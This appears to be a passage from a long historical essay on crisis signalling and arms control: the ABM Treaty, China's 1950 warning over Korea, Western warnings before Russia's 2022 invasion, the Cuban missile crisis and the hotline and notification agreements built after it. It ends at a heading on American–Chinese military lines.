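The setting did not help either. In an August letter (National Security Archive, 1967), Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone. Dobrynin said the large audience had inhibited McNamara, and the lunch had ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin had found him much more convincing when they talked privately.

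Dobrynin also mentioned a long debate inside the Soviet government, in which opponents of an agreement raised technical arguments that a diplomat could not answer. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military. The emergency line that had linked the two capitals since 1963 was no use for this kind of message, because experts needed time to answer one another's questions.

### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

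On 18 September 1967 McNamara publicly repeated his warning that a heavy American ABM system would lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He undercut the warning in the same speech by announcing a lighter system to defend against China. Congress and the military had pressed hard for a deployment, and Johnson faced an election the next year.

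In June 1968 the Senate voted to keep funding the system, and within days Gromyko, by then foreign minister, said that his government was ready for talks. The broadcast reprinted as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016) attributed this to McNamara's protest against the "mad momentum" of the arms race. In 1967, Time's *The Missing Card* had quoted a strategist who gave a different reason to expect progress, which was that the United States had needed something to bargain with and now had it. Because McNamara had announced a weapon and warned against it in the same speech, the timing of the Soviet reply is not enough to tell whether the weapon or the warning persuaded Moscow.

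The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the negotiations, which began in Helsinki in November 1969. By the end of 1970 the two governments had nearly exchanged positions. Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty limited to missile defences, and the Americans insisted that it cover offensive missiles too. On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers at each. They also signed an interim agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

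### Why the Soviet position changed

One explanation is that Soviet scientists accepted the American argument against missile defences and passed it on. Many of them heard it through the Pugwash conferences, meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957. Two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented it at the Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, three years before Glassboro. A smaller Soviet–American study group that grew out of Pugwash continued the discussion. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged his government to accept a moratorium on missile defences. The government refused to let him publish the argument.

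The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case for the scientists' influence. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) cites a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant in Pugwash, that credited its meetings with ideas behind the ABM Treaty. Millionshchikov was praising his own organisation, and he also claimed some credit for five other treaties, but other testimony supports him on missile defence. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* describes a letter in which a later group of Soviet scientists recalled that, in the late 1960s, American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues that simple countermeasures could defeat missile defences and that building them would feed the arms race.

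Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, argues that a small community of American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control around 1960, won support for it in Washington and helped to spread it to Moscow. According to Evangelista, Schelling and Henry Kissinger attended a Harvard–MIT seminar on the subject at that time. Kissinger later helped to negotiate the 1972 agreements as Nixon's adviser. The scientists were well placed to spread the theory because they could discuss the technical details with foreign colleagues and had access to officials at home.

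Three changes also made agreement easier. The first was near parity in missiles. In 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, while its intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 450 to 540 launchers of its two newest types by the middle of 1968. A freeze at that point would have left the Soviet Union behind, and Thompson felt he had to assure Dobrynin that the Americans were not trying to lock in an advantage. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in launcher numbers. Of the three changes, this one best explains why Moscow could accept limits in 1972 that it might have distrusted in 1967.

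Disagreement over inspection had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, and satellites removed that obstacle. Each country could now photograph large radars and missile sites from orbit, and the treaty forbade interference with such monitoring. By 1966 American intelligence could count the launchers at each site around Moscow and tell which sites were under active construction. It could not tell whether another group of Soviet sites was meant to shoot down missiles or aircraft. Satellites also could not count the warheads inside a missile. They therefore help to explain which weapons the two countries limited, but they cannot explain the timing by themselves, because satellite photographs had been available since 1960.

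Cost gave both governments another reason to agree. McNamara estimated that a nationwide system would cost the Soviet Union $20 to $25 billion, and Kosygin complained to Johnson at Glassboro about officials who kept asking him for money. But a government can save money without a treaty. An American briefing, *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), noted that the Soviet Union could build more slowly or stop at a smaller system.

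Critics of the persuasion story think these interests would have been enough on their own. They argue that Soviet leaders wanted to stop an American defence that was likely to be better than their own, and that a treaty was the cheapest way to do it. Some historians add that American policymakers never accepted nuclear parity and kept looking for an advantage. The treaties fit this reading fairly well, because they let the United States put several warheads on each missile, a technology in which it was ahead.

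Rani tests Evangelista's account in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. She thinks Soviet leaders were as likely to have limited missile defences without the scientists' argument as to have needed it. If the scientists did matter, it was by giving leaders another reason for a policy that already suited them. She also suggests that without Pugwash, Soviet negotiators would not have proposed such extensive limits.

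That seems about right. Parity and the American programme explain why Moscow wanted a deal, but either could have led it to ask for equal and much larger defences. To prefer almost none, Soviet leaders had to believe that a defence could make its owner less safe, an idea Kosygin had publicly rejected in 1967. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, but it restrained only part of the race. Both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles for years after signing it.

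## Clear warnings that failed: China in 1950 and the Western allies in 2021–22

In October 1950 the Chinese government had only a few days to stop American troops from crossing the 38th parallel into North Korea. It warned the United States against crossing, but the troops crossed anyway, and within weeks the two countries were at war. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and its allies spent months warning Russia not to invade Ukraine, but Russia invaded. Both warnings came before the act and left little doubt about what the senders wanted, so the failures need another explanation.

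### Zhou Enlai's message

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. On 27 June, President Truman sent the American Seventh Fleet into the strait between mainland China and Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had retreated after losing the Chinese civil war. In mid-September the UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, landed troops at Inchon, behind the North Korean army, which soon collapsed. His forces then approached the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas.

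China first warned in public, when its premier and foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, said it would not stand idle "should imperialism wantonly invade the territory of its neighbour" (China Mail, *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel*, 1950). He did not say what would count as an invasion, although South Korean troops were already crossing the parallel.

On the night of 2 to 3 October Zhou called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and gave a more exact warning. According to the Chinese record in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), he said that if American troops crossed the parallel, China could not sit by and would *guan*, which roughly means to take charge of a matter. He also called for an immediate end to the fighting, the withdrawal of foreign troops and a settlement through the UN. Panikkar said that the Americans might cross within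 twelve hours, but his government would need eighteen hours after receiving his telegram to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

The message went to New Delhi and reached Washington on 3 October. One copy came through the American embassy in London, according to a later telegram by Penfield (1951), a diplomat there. The State Department passed the warning to the Army the same day, according to Thompson's *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)*. Two days later Webb (1950), the acting Secretary of State, described it to American embassies. In his version, China would send troops into North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The Chinese record mentions no soldiers and only implies the exemption for South Koreans, so the relay through other governments had, if anything, made the threat clearer.

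### Why Washington discounted it

*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) uses archives to trace the American reaction day by day. Truman had authorised MacArthur to cross the parallel on 27 September, about six days before Zhou's message. The decision could still be reversed, because American troops were waiting south of the parallel for the UN General Assembly to approve the advance. On 3 October U. Alexis Johnson, a State Department official, suggested sending only South Korean troops north, which would have met Zhou's condition. The department's China office wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". Its head, O. Edmund Clubb, wanted to explore an Indian proposal for a settlement.

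Their superiors disagreed, partly because of the messenger. The United States did not recognise the Communist government and had no embassy in Beijing, so it depended on India's ambassador, whom many American officials distrusted. A CIA memorandum of 2 October had already dismissed earlier Indian warnings as politically biased. Panikkar had also seemed to confirm on 20 September that China was taking no direct part in the war, although he warned that crossing the parallel might change this.

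The reported threshold for Chinese intervention had also changed. Early in September the American consul general in Hong Kong, James Wilkinson, reported that Zhou had threatened to fight if UN forces approached the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Later that month he reported that China would stay out unless "provoked". After the message of 3 October, he thought Zhou was posing as a champion of Asian nationalism, and the ambassador in Moscow called the warning a ploy.

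American officials also thought they knew what China's interests were. Most of them believed that Moscow controlled Chinese policy, so when the Soviet Union stayed out of the war they expected China to do the same. They thought China's best moment to intervene had been the summer, when UN forces were close to defeat. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, said it would be "sheer madness" for China to enter the war. He assumed Chinese leaders would weigh the costs as he did and would believe the United States when it said it had no designs on China. But those leaders could also see the American fleet near Taiwan, and American aircraft had hit targets in Manchuria, the Chinese region north of Korea.

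Once officials had decided the warning was a test of nerve, heeding it looked dangerous to them. On 6 October Henderson (1950), the ambassador in New Delhi, gave a senior Indian official a memorandum on American policy in Korea. The official called it helpful but said it left open the important question of what to do next. Henderson replied that hesitating because of Chinese threats might encourage China to intervene. He wanted non-communist governments to tell Beijing that it would lose their sympathy if it intervened.

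The warning did make Washington more worried. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, sent MacArthur new instructions solely on Chinese intervention. If Chinese troops appeared, he was to keep fighting as long as he had a reasonable chance of success. The CIA judged in *Critical Situations in the Far East*, an estimate of 12 October, that Chinese ground forces could intervene "effectively, but not necessarily decisively". On 15 October Truman met MacArthur on Wake Island and asked him about the danger. MacArthur answered that China could get at most 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu and that his forces would slaughter them. By 19 October Chinese divisions were crossing the river.

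### Did China mean it?

Chinese and Russian documents that scholars have since obtained make the American sceptics look less foolish, because they show that China's government had not firmly decided to intervene when Zhou made his threat to Panikkar. *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (Kim, 2016) reports that on 3 October, the date of the Panikkar message, Mao Zedong told the Soviet and North Korean governments that China would not send troops. On 11 October Zhou agreed with Stalin that China would stay out, and Mao confirmed this the next day. The Chinese leadership reversed the decision at an emergency meeting on 13 October, after American troops had crossed the parallel.

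He was not simply bluffing either. On 2 July he had told Stalin that Chinese soldiers disguised as Koreans would fight if the Americans crossed the parallel, and asked for Soviet air cover. By early August China had assembled most of a new army on the Korean border. Mao's hesitation in October had much to do with how much help Stalin would give, and American analysts could not observe that.

Historians disagree about whether stopping at the parallel would have kept China out. Allen Whiting, writing in 1960 from intelligence reports, newspapers and broadcasts, argued that China reacted reluctantly to a threat to its border after Inchon. On his account, a promise to stay south of the line could have worked. Thomas Christensen puts more weight on politics in Washington, where the Truman administration was trying to win public support for higher defence spending. Like Whiting, he treats the war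 as partly a misunderstanding, and he notes that the two governments had no reliable way to talk to each other.

Chen Jian is more doubtful that restraint would have been enough, because he thinks Mao's main motive was to spread revolution. Kim's evidence also complicates Whiting's account, because it shows that Mao was eager to send troops in August, when the Americans were still far south of the parallel and a quick North Korean victory would have strengthened his new government at home. But the same documents show that he twice decided in October to stay out, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to fight. An American halt at the parallel would probably have considerably strengthened the case in Beijing for staying out.

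### The incentive to hide strength

Schelling was puzzled that China hid its army as it entered North Korea, when a large force in plain view might have deterred the Americans. Chinese soldiers moved along mountain roads under orders to hide during the day and to stand still if an aircraft passed over. By late November China had more than 300,000 men in Korea, while MacArthur's headquarters estimated at most about 70,000. The Chinese forces defeated the offensive he had launched to end the war by Christmas, but they could not have deterred him from launching it because most of them had gone undetected.

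*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) explains the secrecy with a model of a crisis. One state knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand. The other state can accept or refuse, and if it refuses, it can pay to mobilise more forces before the war begins. A strong state that proves its strength may get a better settlement. But if the other state still refuses, the strong state must fight an opponent that now has more reason to prepare.

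Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a strong sender would win a war 70 per cent of the time against an unprepared receiver and 40 per cent of the time against a prepared one. For a weak sender, the figures would be 30 and 25 per cent. If extra mobilisation uses resources worth a tenth of what is in dispute, it is worthwhile against a strong opponent, where it adds 30 points to the receiver's chance of winning, but not against a weak one, where it adds 5. The receiver will mobilise if it thinks the chance of facing a strong opponent is above one in five. A strong sender therefore has a reason to keep that estimate low, and in some cases it does best by making the modest demand that a weak state would make.

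Slantchev sees this pattern in Zhou's message. It asked only that American troops stay south of the parallel, came through a channel the Americans distrusted, and had no conspicuous deployment behind it. China hid its columns because it feared American air attacks. Slantchev thinks the Americans were wrong about China but had reasonable grounds for their judgment, since they could see no costly signal.

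The argument fits late October and November better than it fits the message of 3 October. Mao had not yet decided to fight when the message was sent, which may be why the signal was weak. After the decision of 13 October, surprise became much more valuable. Quek compared China's signals before and after it decided on war in Korea in 1950, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, and found that the signals changed with its incentives. Kim, however, thinks Chinese leaders sent troops hoping that the Americans would stop near Pyongyang without a fight. If so, hiding the troops defeated that purpose.

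More openness might not have been enough, because someone who expects a bluff can treat even a visible army as part of it. In early September the CIA already estimated that China had 210,000 troops in Manchuria, and Wilkinson thought China had placed some of them there for Americans to see.

AI developers face a version of this dilemma. A company that wants to prove that its new model is dangerous has to show what the model can do, and its rivals then learn how far ahead the company is and perhaps which methods work. If it keeps the evidence secret, its rivals have only its word that the model is dangerous.

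Being right in 1950 did improve China's credibility. When Zhou issued another warning early in 1951, British officials mostly took it for propaganda, but Penfield found them worried that he might mean it this time too.

### Ukraine: a warning with the evidence attached

In the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. President Biden told the main European allies this and sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow in early November. Burns met senior officials, spoke to President Putin by telephone, and told them what the United States knew and how it would respond to an invasion. He later said they were unmoved.

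The United States and Britain then published much of their evidence, which China had avoided doing in 1950. In early December American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In January the British government named a politician it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government in Kyiv. In February American officials described a Russian plan to film a faked Ukrainian attack, with actors playing mourners. These releases were costly signals of a kind, because they risked exposing sources and would have embarrassed both governments if Russia had not invaded. Western officials had mentioned 16 February to the press as a possible invasion date, and Russian officials mocked them when it passed without an invasion.

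The allies issued a deterrent threat alongside the evidence. On 12 December 2021 the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, said that further aggression would bring "massive consequences and severe cost". Biden gave Putin a similar message in a video call. Allied governments agreed on the general threat but not on all the details. They argued over whether to cut Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging network. They also differed on military aid to Ukraine. In January, Germany offered 5,000 helmets while Britain was flying in anti-tank weapons.

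Some of the people the warning was meant to help did not believe it. President Zelensky complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. He later said that openly preparing the public would have cost the country $7 billion a month. French and German officials had seen much of the American intelligence, but many remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said his country's services had expected conquering Ukraine to do Russia so much harm that it would choose another option. Acheson had reasoned the same way about China. The French were right about the harm but wrongly assumed that Putin foresaw it. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February, and had to leave by road.

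### What the disclosures achieved

The disclosures helped discredit Russia's pretext for war. On 18 February the Russian-backed leaders in eastern Ukraine released videos ordering civilians to flee what they claimed was an imminent Ukrainian attack. Journalists who were expecting a pretext of this kind checked the files and found that the leaders had recorded the videos two days earlier. Few governments outside Russia's closest partners accepted its account of the war, and on 2 March, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw.

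Months of shared intelligence also gave the allies time to draft sanctions, and the clearest gain was that they could act within days. Germany suspended the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline on 22 February, after Putin recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent states. The warnings' effect on the allies' unity is harder to judge, because Russia's advance on Kyiv would have united them to some extent anyway.

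The threat did not prevent the invasion. Biden said afterwards that nobody had expected sanctions to prevent anything, but his vice-president, Kamala Harris, had said four days before the invasion that their purpose was deterrence.

### Why the threat did not deter Putin

Putin had reasons to doubt that the sanctions would be severe. The allies had imposed fairly mild ones after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the European Union bought around 40 per cent of its imported gas from Russia. In January Biden had suggested in public that the allies might disagree about how to answer a "minor incursion", a remark that his staff hurried to correct. When the allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody predicting the sanctions could have imagined it. He may have been exaggerating, but the allies had not named this measure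 in advance. Naming it might have strengthened the threat, but it would also have given Russia time to move the money, a financial version of the problem Slantchev describes.

Other evidence suggests that Putin expected heavy sanctions and accepted them. Russia had spent years building up reserves of more than $600 billion. On 18 February he said the West would find a reason to impose sanctions whatever Russia did. If he believed this, the threat lacked the implied promise that Schelling thought essential, that Russia would avoid the sanctions by holding back. But he may equally have said it to make a decision he had already made look forced.

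Putin also seems to have expected a quick victory. Riot police travelled with some of the first columns towards Kyiv, which makes sense if planners expected to control crowds in an occupied city. Many in the West expected a short war too. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv might fall within 72 hours. Putin could have hoped that a quick victory would limit the damage from sanctions, because European governments would lose interest in punishing Russia once they had a new government in Kyiv to deal with.

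Critics of the allies point out that they had ruled out fighting. Biden said on 8 December that sending American troops to defend Ukraine was not on the table, and later that shooting between Americans and Russians would mean a world war. In July 1914 the German chancellor changed course only when he heard that Britain would fight, and Putin received no comparable warning. But a threat to fight a nuclear power over a country outside NATO would have been hard to believe, and Putin had probably assumed that the Americans would stay out. By ruling out troops publicly, Biden gave up some useful uncertainty but reassured American voters and allies.

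These explanations are compatible, and the evidence about Putin's thinking is indirect. His expectation of a quick victory probably matters most, because it also explains why heavy sanctions might have looked bearable. That expectation was a mistake about Ukraine, so more proof of Western resolve would not have corrected it. Evidence that Ukraine could hold out might have, but American officials had none to offer because most of them expected Ukraine to lose.

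### Disbelieved or outweighed

The two failures can be distinguished by what the receiver would have done if it had fully believed the warning. Truman's directive of late September allowed MacArthur to advance only if China had not intervened and was not expected to, so if American leaders had believed Zhou on 3 October, their own orders would have required them to stop. Putin knew that the Americans had his plans and probably expected some sanctions, but he still judged the invasion worthwhile.

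A sender whose warning is doubted can try to make it more credible by using a trusted channel, keeping its condition consistent or taking a step that a bluffer would avoid. If the receiver believes the warning and goes ahead anyway, the sender has to make the consequences worse, offer something better in return for restraint, or change the receiver's estimate of what it will gain, rather than repeat the warning more forcefully.

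A warning may have to prove more as a crisis develops. By 9 October 1950, the Joint Chiefs were telling MacArthur to fight on against Chinese troops if he thought he could win, and he believed he could. Convincing Washington that China would intervene would then no longer have been enough. Zhou would also have had to convince it that China could fight the American army to a standstill, but his government was hiding the evidence.

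## The Cuban missile crisis and the emergency lines built after it

In September 1962 President Kennedy twice publicly warned the Soviet Union against basing offensive missiles in Cuba, but Khrushchev had decided in May to send them, and the warnings did not stop him. In October the two governments came close to war before they settled the crisis through letters, radio broadcasts and private talks. Their messages had travelled so slowly that they then built a permanent communication line between the capitals, and over the next 25 years they added trained staff and rules about when to use it. The United States and China have also built such lines, but China has sometimes refused to answer them in a crisis.

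### Kennedy's late warnings

Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, date Khrushchev's idea of placing missiles in Cuba to late April 1962. Fidel Castro accepted the missiles on 30 May, and Soviet cargo ships were leaving for Cuba by mid-July. Kennedy gave his first warning on 4 September, saying that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive missiles appeared on the island. On 13 September he added that the United States would do whatever it must to protect itself if Cuba became an offensive base. Two days later a Soviet freighter docked at the port of Mariel, apparently carrying the first medium-range missiles.

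American leaders were united behind the warning, since the Senate backed the use of force by 86 votes to one. But Kennedy seems to have thought he was forbidding something the Soviets did not intend to do. Moscow had not told its ambassador, Dobrynin, about the missiles, and on 4 September he gave assurances that no such weapons would go to Cuba. On 19 September American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders would almost certainly see the deployment as too provocative. According to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, Khrushchev had reacted to the first warning by adding short-range nuclear weapons to the shipment.

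The warnings did limit Kennedy's own choices. On 16 October, after an American U-2 spy plane had photographed the missiles, he told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier "that we don't care". Because he had promised to act, he thought doing nothing would now be more dangerous. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

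An earlier warning might have worked, but nobody in Washington had a reason to send one in April. Even in August, the director of the CIA was almost the only senior official who suspected that the missiles were coming.

### 26 to 28 October

Khrushchev's first offer took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy. A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow on 26 October at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy had to translate it and telegraph it in four sections. According to the heading on the State Department's text, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the department passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m.

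The letter proposed that Kennedy promise not to invade Cuba, and said Soviet military specialists would then no longer be needed there. It didn't plainly offer to remove the missiles. American officials read it as such an offer, partly because Aleksandr Fomin, the chief Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, had suggested that bargain to a television reporter, John Scali, at lunch that day. They assumed that Fomin spoke for Moscow, but Chang and Kornbluh report later evidence that he was acting without authorisation.

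The next day, Khrushchev avoided the delay by using the radio. At 9 a.m. Washington time on 27 October, Radio Moscow began broadcasting a second letter, which also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The full text reached a White House news ticker at 11:03. Broadcasting the demand was faster but made it harder to accept, because the Turkish government and the other NATO allies heard it too. Kennedy was inclined to make the trade, but most of his advisers feared that doing so openly would split the alliance.

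Meanwhile, forces on both sides were acting without orders from their leaders. At mid-morning a U-2 on an air-sampling flight from Alaska strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. American fighters, probably armed with nuclear missiles, went to escort it home. Khrushchev later complained to Kennedy that his forces could have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, as Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) recounts. Around noon, local Soviet commanders in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers assumed the Kremlin had ordered the attack as an escalation, but Kennedy decided not to retaliate.

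Before the third incident, the United States told the Soviet government how American ships would signal submarines to surface. In *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24*, Rusk (1962) asked the embassy to explain that the ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals". The National Security Archive (2012) finds that the State Department passed the notice to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders say they never received it.

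One of those submarines, B-59, surfaced on the night of 27 October with exhausted batteries and a nuclear torpedo aboard. American aircraft flew low over it, shining searchlights and firing cannon. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Crew members and a fellow commander later said he ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. While a signalman and his equipment blocked the stairway, Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down. The National Security Archive notes that the other witnesses had not seen the exchange on the conning tower, and that Arkhipov avoided the question of nuclear weapons in his only known public account. The danger is well attested, but how close Savitsky came to firing is less certain.

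### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin

At about 7:15 that evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, telephoned Dobrynin and asked him to come to the Justice Department, where they met alone half an hour later. Dobrynin (1962) reported the conversation to Moscow in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. By his account, Kennedy said that if American planes began to return fire over Cuba, a chain reaction would be hard to stop. Kennedy also said that the government would bomb the missile bases if it had to, and that millions might then die. He wanted an answer the next day, but called this a request rather than an ultimatum.

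When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. The United States would need four or five months to withdraw its missiles, and the president could say nothing about it publicly. Only two or three other people in Washington knew of the assurance.

Robert Kennedy's account, written three days later in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), is firmer. He recorded telling Dobrynin that there could be "no quid pro quo" over Turkey. A crossed-out sentence in the memorandum predicts a satisfactory outcome after four or five months. Dobrynin's account is probably more reliable on this point, because he wrote it the same night for a government that had to act on it, and because the crossed-out sentence supports it. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the assurance a "hedged promise".

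The president could threaten Khrushchev through Dobrynin and, in the same conversation, offer him something for complying. Keeping the offer private avoided an open quarrel with NATO, and explaining his hurry made the deadline look less like a test of nerve. But messages from the embassy to Moscow were slow. Dobrynin later recalled that his embassy sent its coded telegrams through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle.

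President Kennedy sent his written reply at 8:05 p.m. and gave it to the press at once to save time. He offered to lift the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed the missiles under United Nations supervision, and did not mention Turkey. At 9 a.m. on 28 October Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance. Kennedy answered the broadcast that afternoon, before the official text had reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

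The assurance on Turkey probably did not decide the matter. Fursenko and Naftali find that Khrushchev had already told his colleagues he meant to retreat before Dobrynin's report arrived during their meeting. The report probably made the retreat easier and more urgent. The United States removed the Jupiters from Turkey by the end of April 1963. Both governments kept the exchange secret, so many Americans believed for years that firmness alone had won, which is a poor lesson for another crisis.

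### The hotline of 1963

On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build a direct line, which opened on 30 August. The line carried text, though films often show a red telephone. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a telegraph circuit running from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with teletype machines at each end. A radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. Each government promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

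Each side wrote in its own language. According to Crypto Museum, this reduced the risk of misunderstanding and left time to interpret a message. On the telephone, a leader would have had to rely on an interpreter working quickly and might have answered in anger. Text also gave advisers an exact record to study.

The main American terminal was in the Pentagon, where soldiers worked eight-hour shifts in pairs. One, an officer fluent in Russian, translated, and the other looked after the equipment. They tested the line every hour. A former operator quoted in the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* sent passages from an American geography schoolbook, because he wanted text that was neither propaganda nor offensive. The Soviet operators replied to the first American test message with a description of the sun setting over Moscow. A Finnish farmer once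 ploughed through the cable, and without the hourly tests nobody would have known about a break like that until a crisis began.

Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Kosygin sent a message early that morning, Washington time. McNamara later recalled that a duty officer phoned to ask him what to do with it, because the line ended in the Pentagon, not the White House. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages during the six days of fighting.

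On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it, and Soviet ships watching the American fleet might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. He used the line to tell Kosygin that they were only going to investigate, and Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to the Egyptian president. This was an incident notification, and it worked because Johnson sent it before anyone in Moscow had to guess what the aircraft were doing.

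Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria. Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast while writing back that he was pressing Israel to stop. A ceasefire took hold that day. The hotline let leaders send both threats and explanations faster, so whether it calmed a crisis depended on what they wrote.

### Rules, admirals and watch officers

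The 1963 agreement did not list the events that called for a message. A government that has had an accident may prefer to say nothing, out of embarrassment or for fear of being disbelieved. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on some events that would require a message. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also had to do so if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. Each would also announce tests of missiles that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

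A government that volunteers an explanation may look frightened or guilty. It is less likely to give that impression when a treaty requires it to send a notice after an agreed trigger, because its rival follows the same rule. A separate agreement of the same date added satellite circuits to the hotline. Under the *Annex to the Agreement*, the old circuits stayed in use until both governments agreed they were no longer needed.

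American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft often followed one another closely, blocked one another's way and pretended to attack. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped an American destroyer in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. In May 1972 the American navy secretary and the Soviet naval commander signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow. It required captains to keep clear of the ships they were watching and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. It also established signals for captains to show what they were about to do.

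Naval attachés passed on complaints about incidents, and delegations of officers met every year to review them. These meetings were mostly private, and the participants were sailors who understood what the other captain should have done. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other contact stopped. Serious incidents became less common after 1972, although warmer relations may account for some of the early improvement. The agreement could not settle a dispute about where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea.

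In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Watch officers at the centres work around the clock, exchanging standard notices about missile launches, inspections and the movement of weapons. Leaders do not use the centres to negotiate. Under the New START treaty alone, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023. Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in February 2023 but said it would continue to announce missile launches. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. The Russian government said its centre had sent an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed it had received a brief notice.

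### Able Archer, 1983

In a November 1983 exercise called Able Archer, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet leadership was already nervous. Since 1981 its intelligence services had been collecting signs of a possible surprise attack, and NATO was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

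The hotline was working, but neither government used it to discuss the exercise. American officials didn't know how seriously some people in Moscow were taking it, so they saw no need to explain it. Soviet officials who suspected an attack had little reason to ask, because an attacker would have denied it and the question would have revealed what they were watching for. The exercise involved few troops, so the existing rules on announcing large manoeuvres did not apply.

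Historians disagree about how close NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer came to causing a war. A secret review for the American president in 1990 concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders recognised the exercise and never expected an attack. Soviet forces did go on alert, but this doesn't show that the leadership was preparing to strike first. The American general Leonard Perroots noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. He later said he had been lucky, because he had not known how alarmed the Soviets were.

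Advance notice does not depend on anyone spotting a misunderstanding first. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to give the other at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers every year.

Intelligence sometimes reveals a misreading in time to correct it. In October 2020, American agencies reported that Chinese officials feared an American attack. General Milley called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming, and he called again in January 2021 after the riot at the Capitol. He told the Senate that he made both calls to reassure the Chinese.

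### American–Chinese military lines

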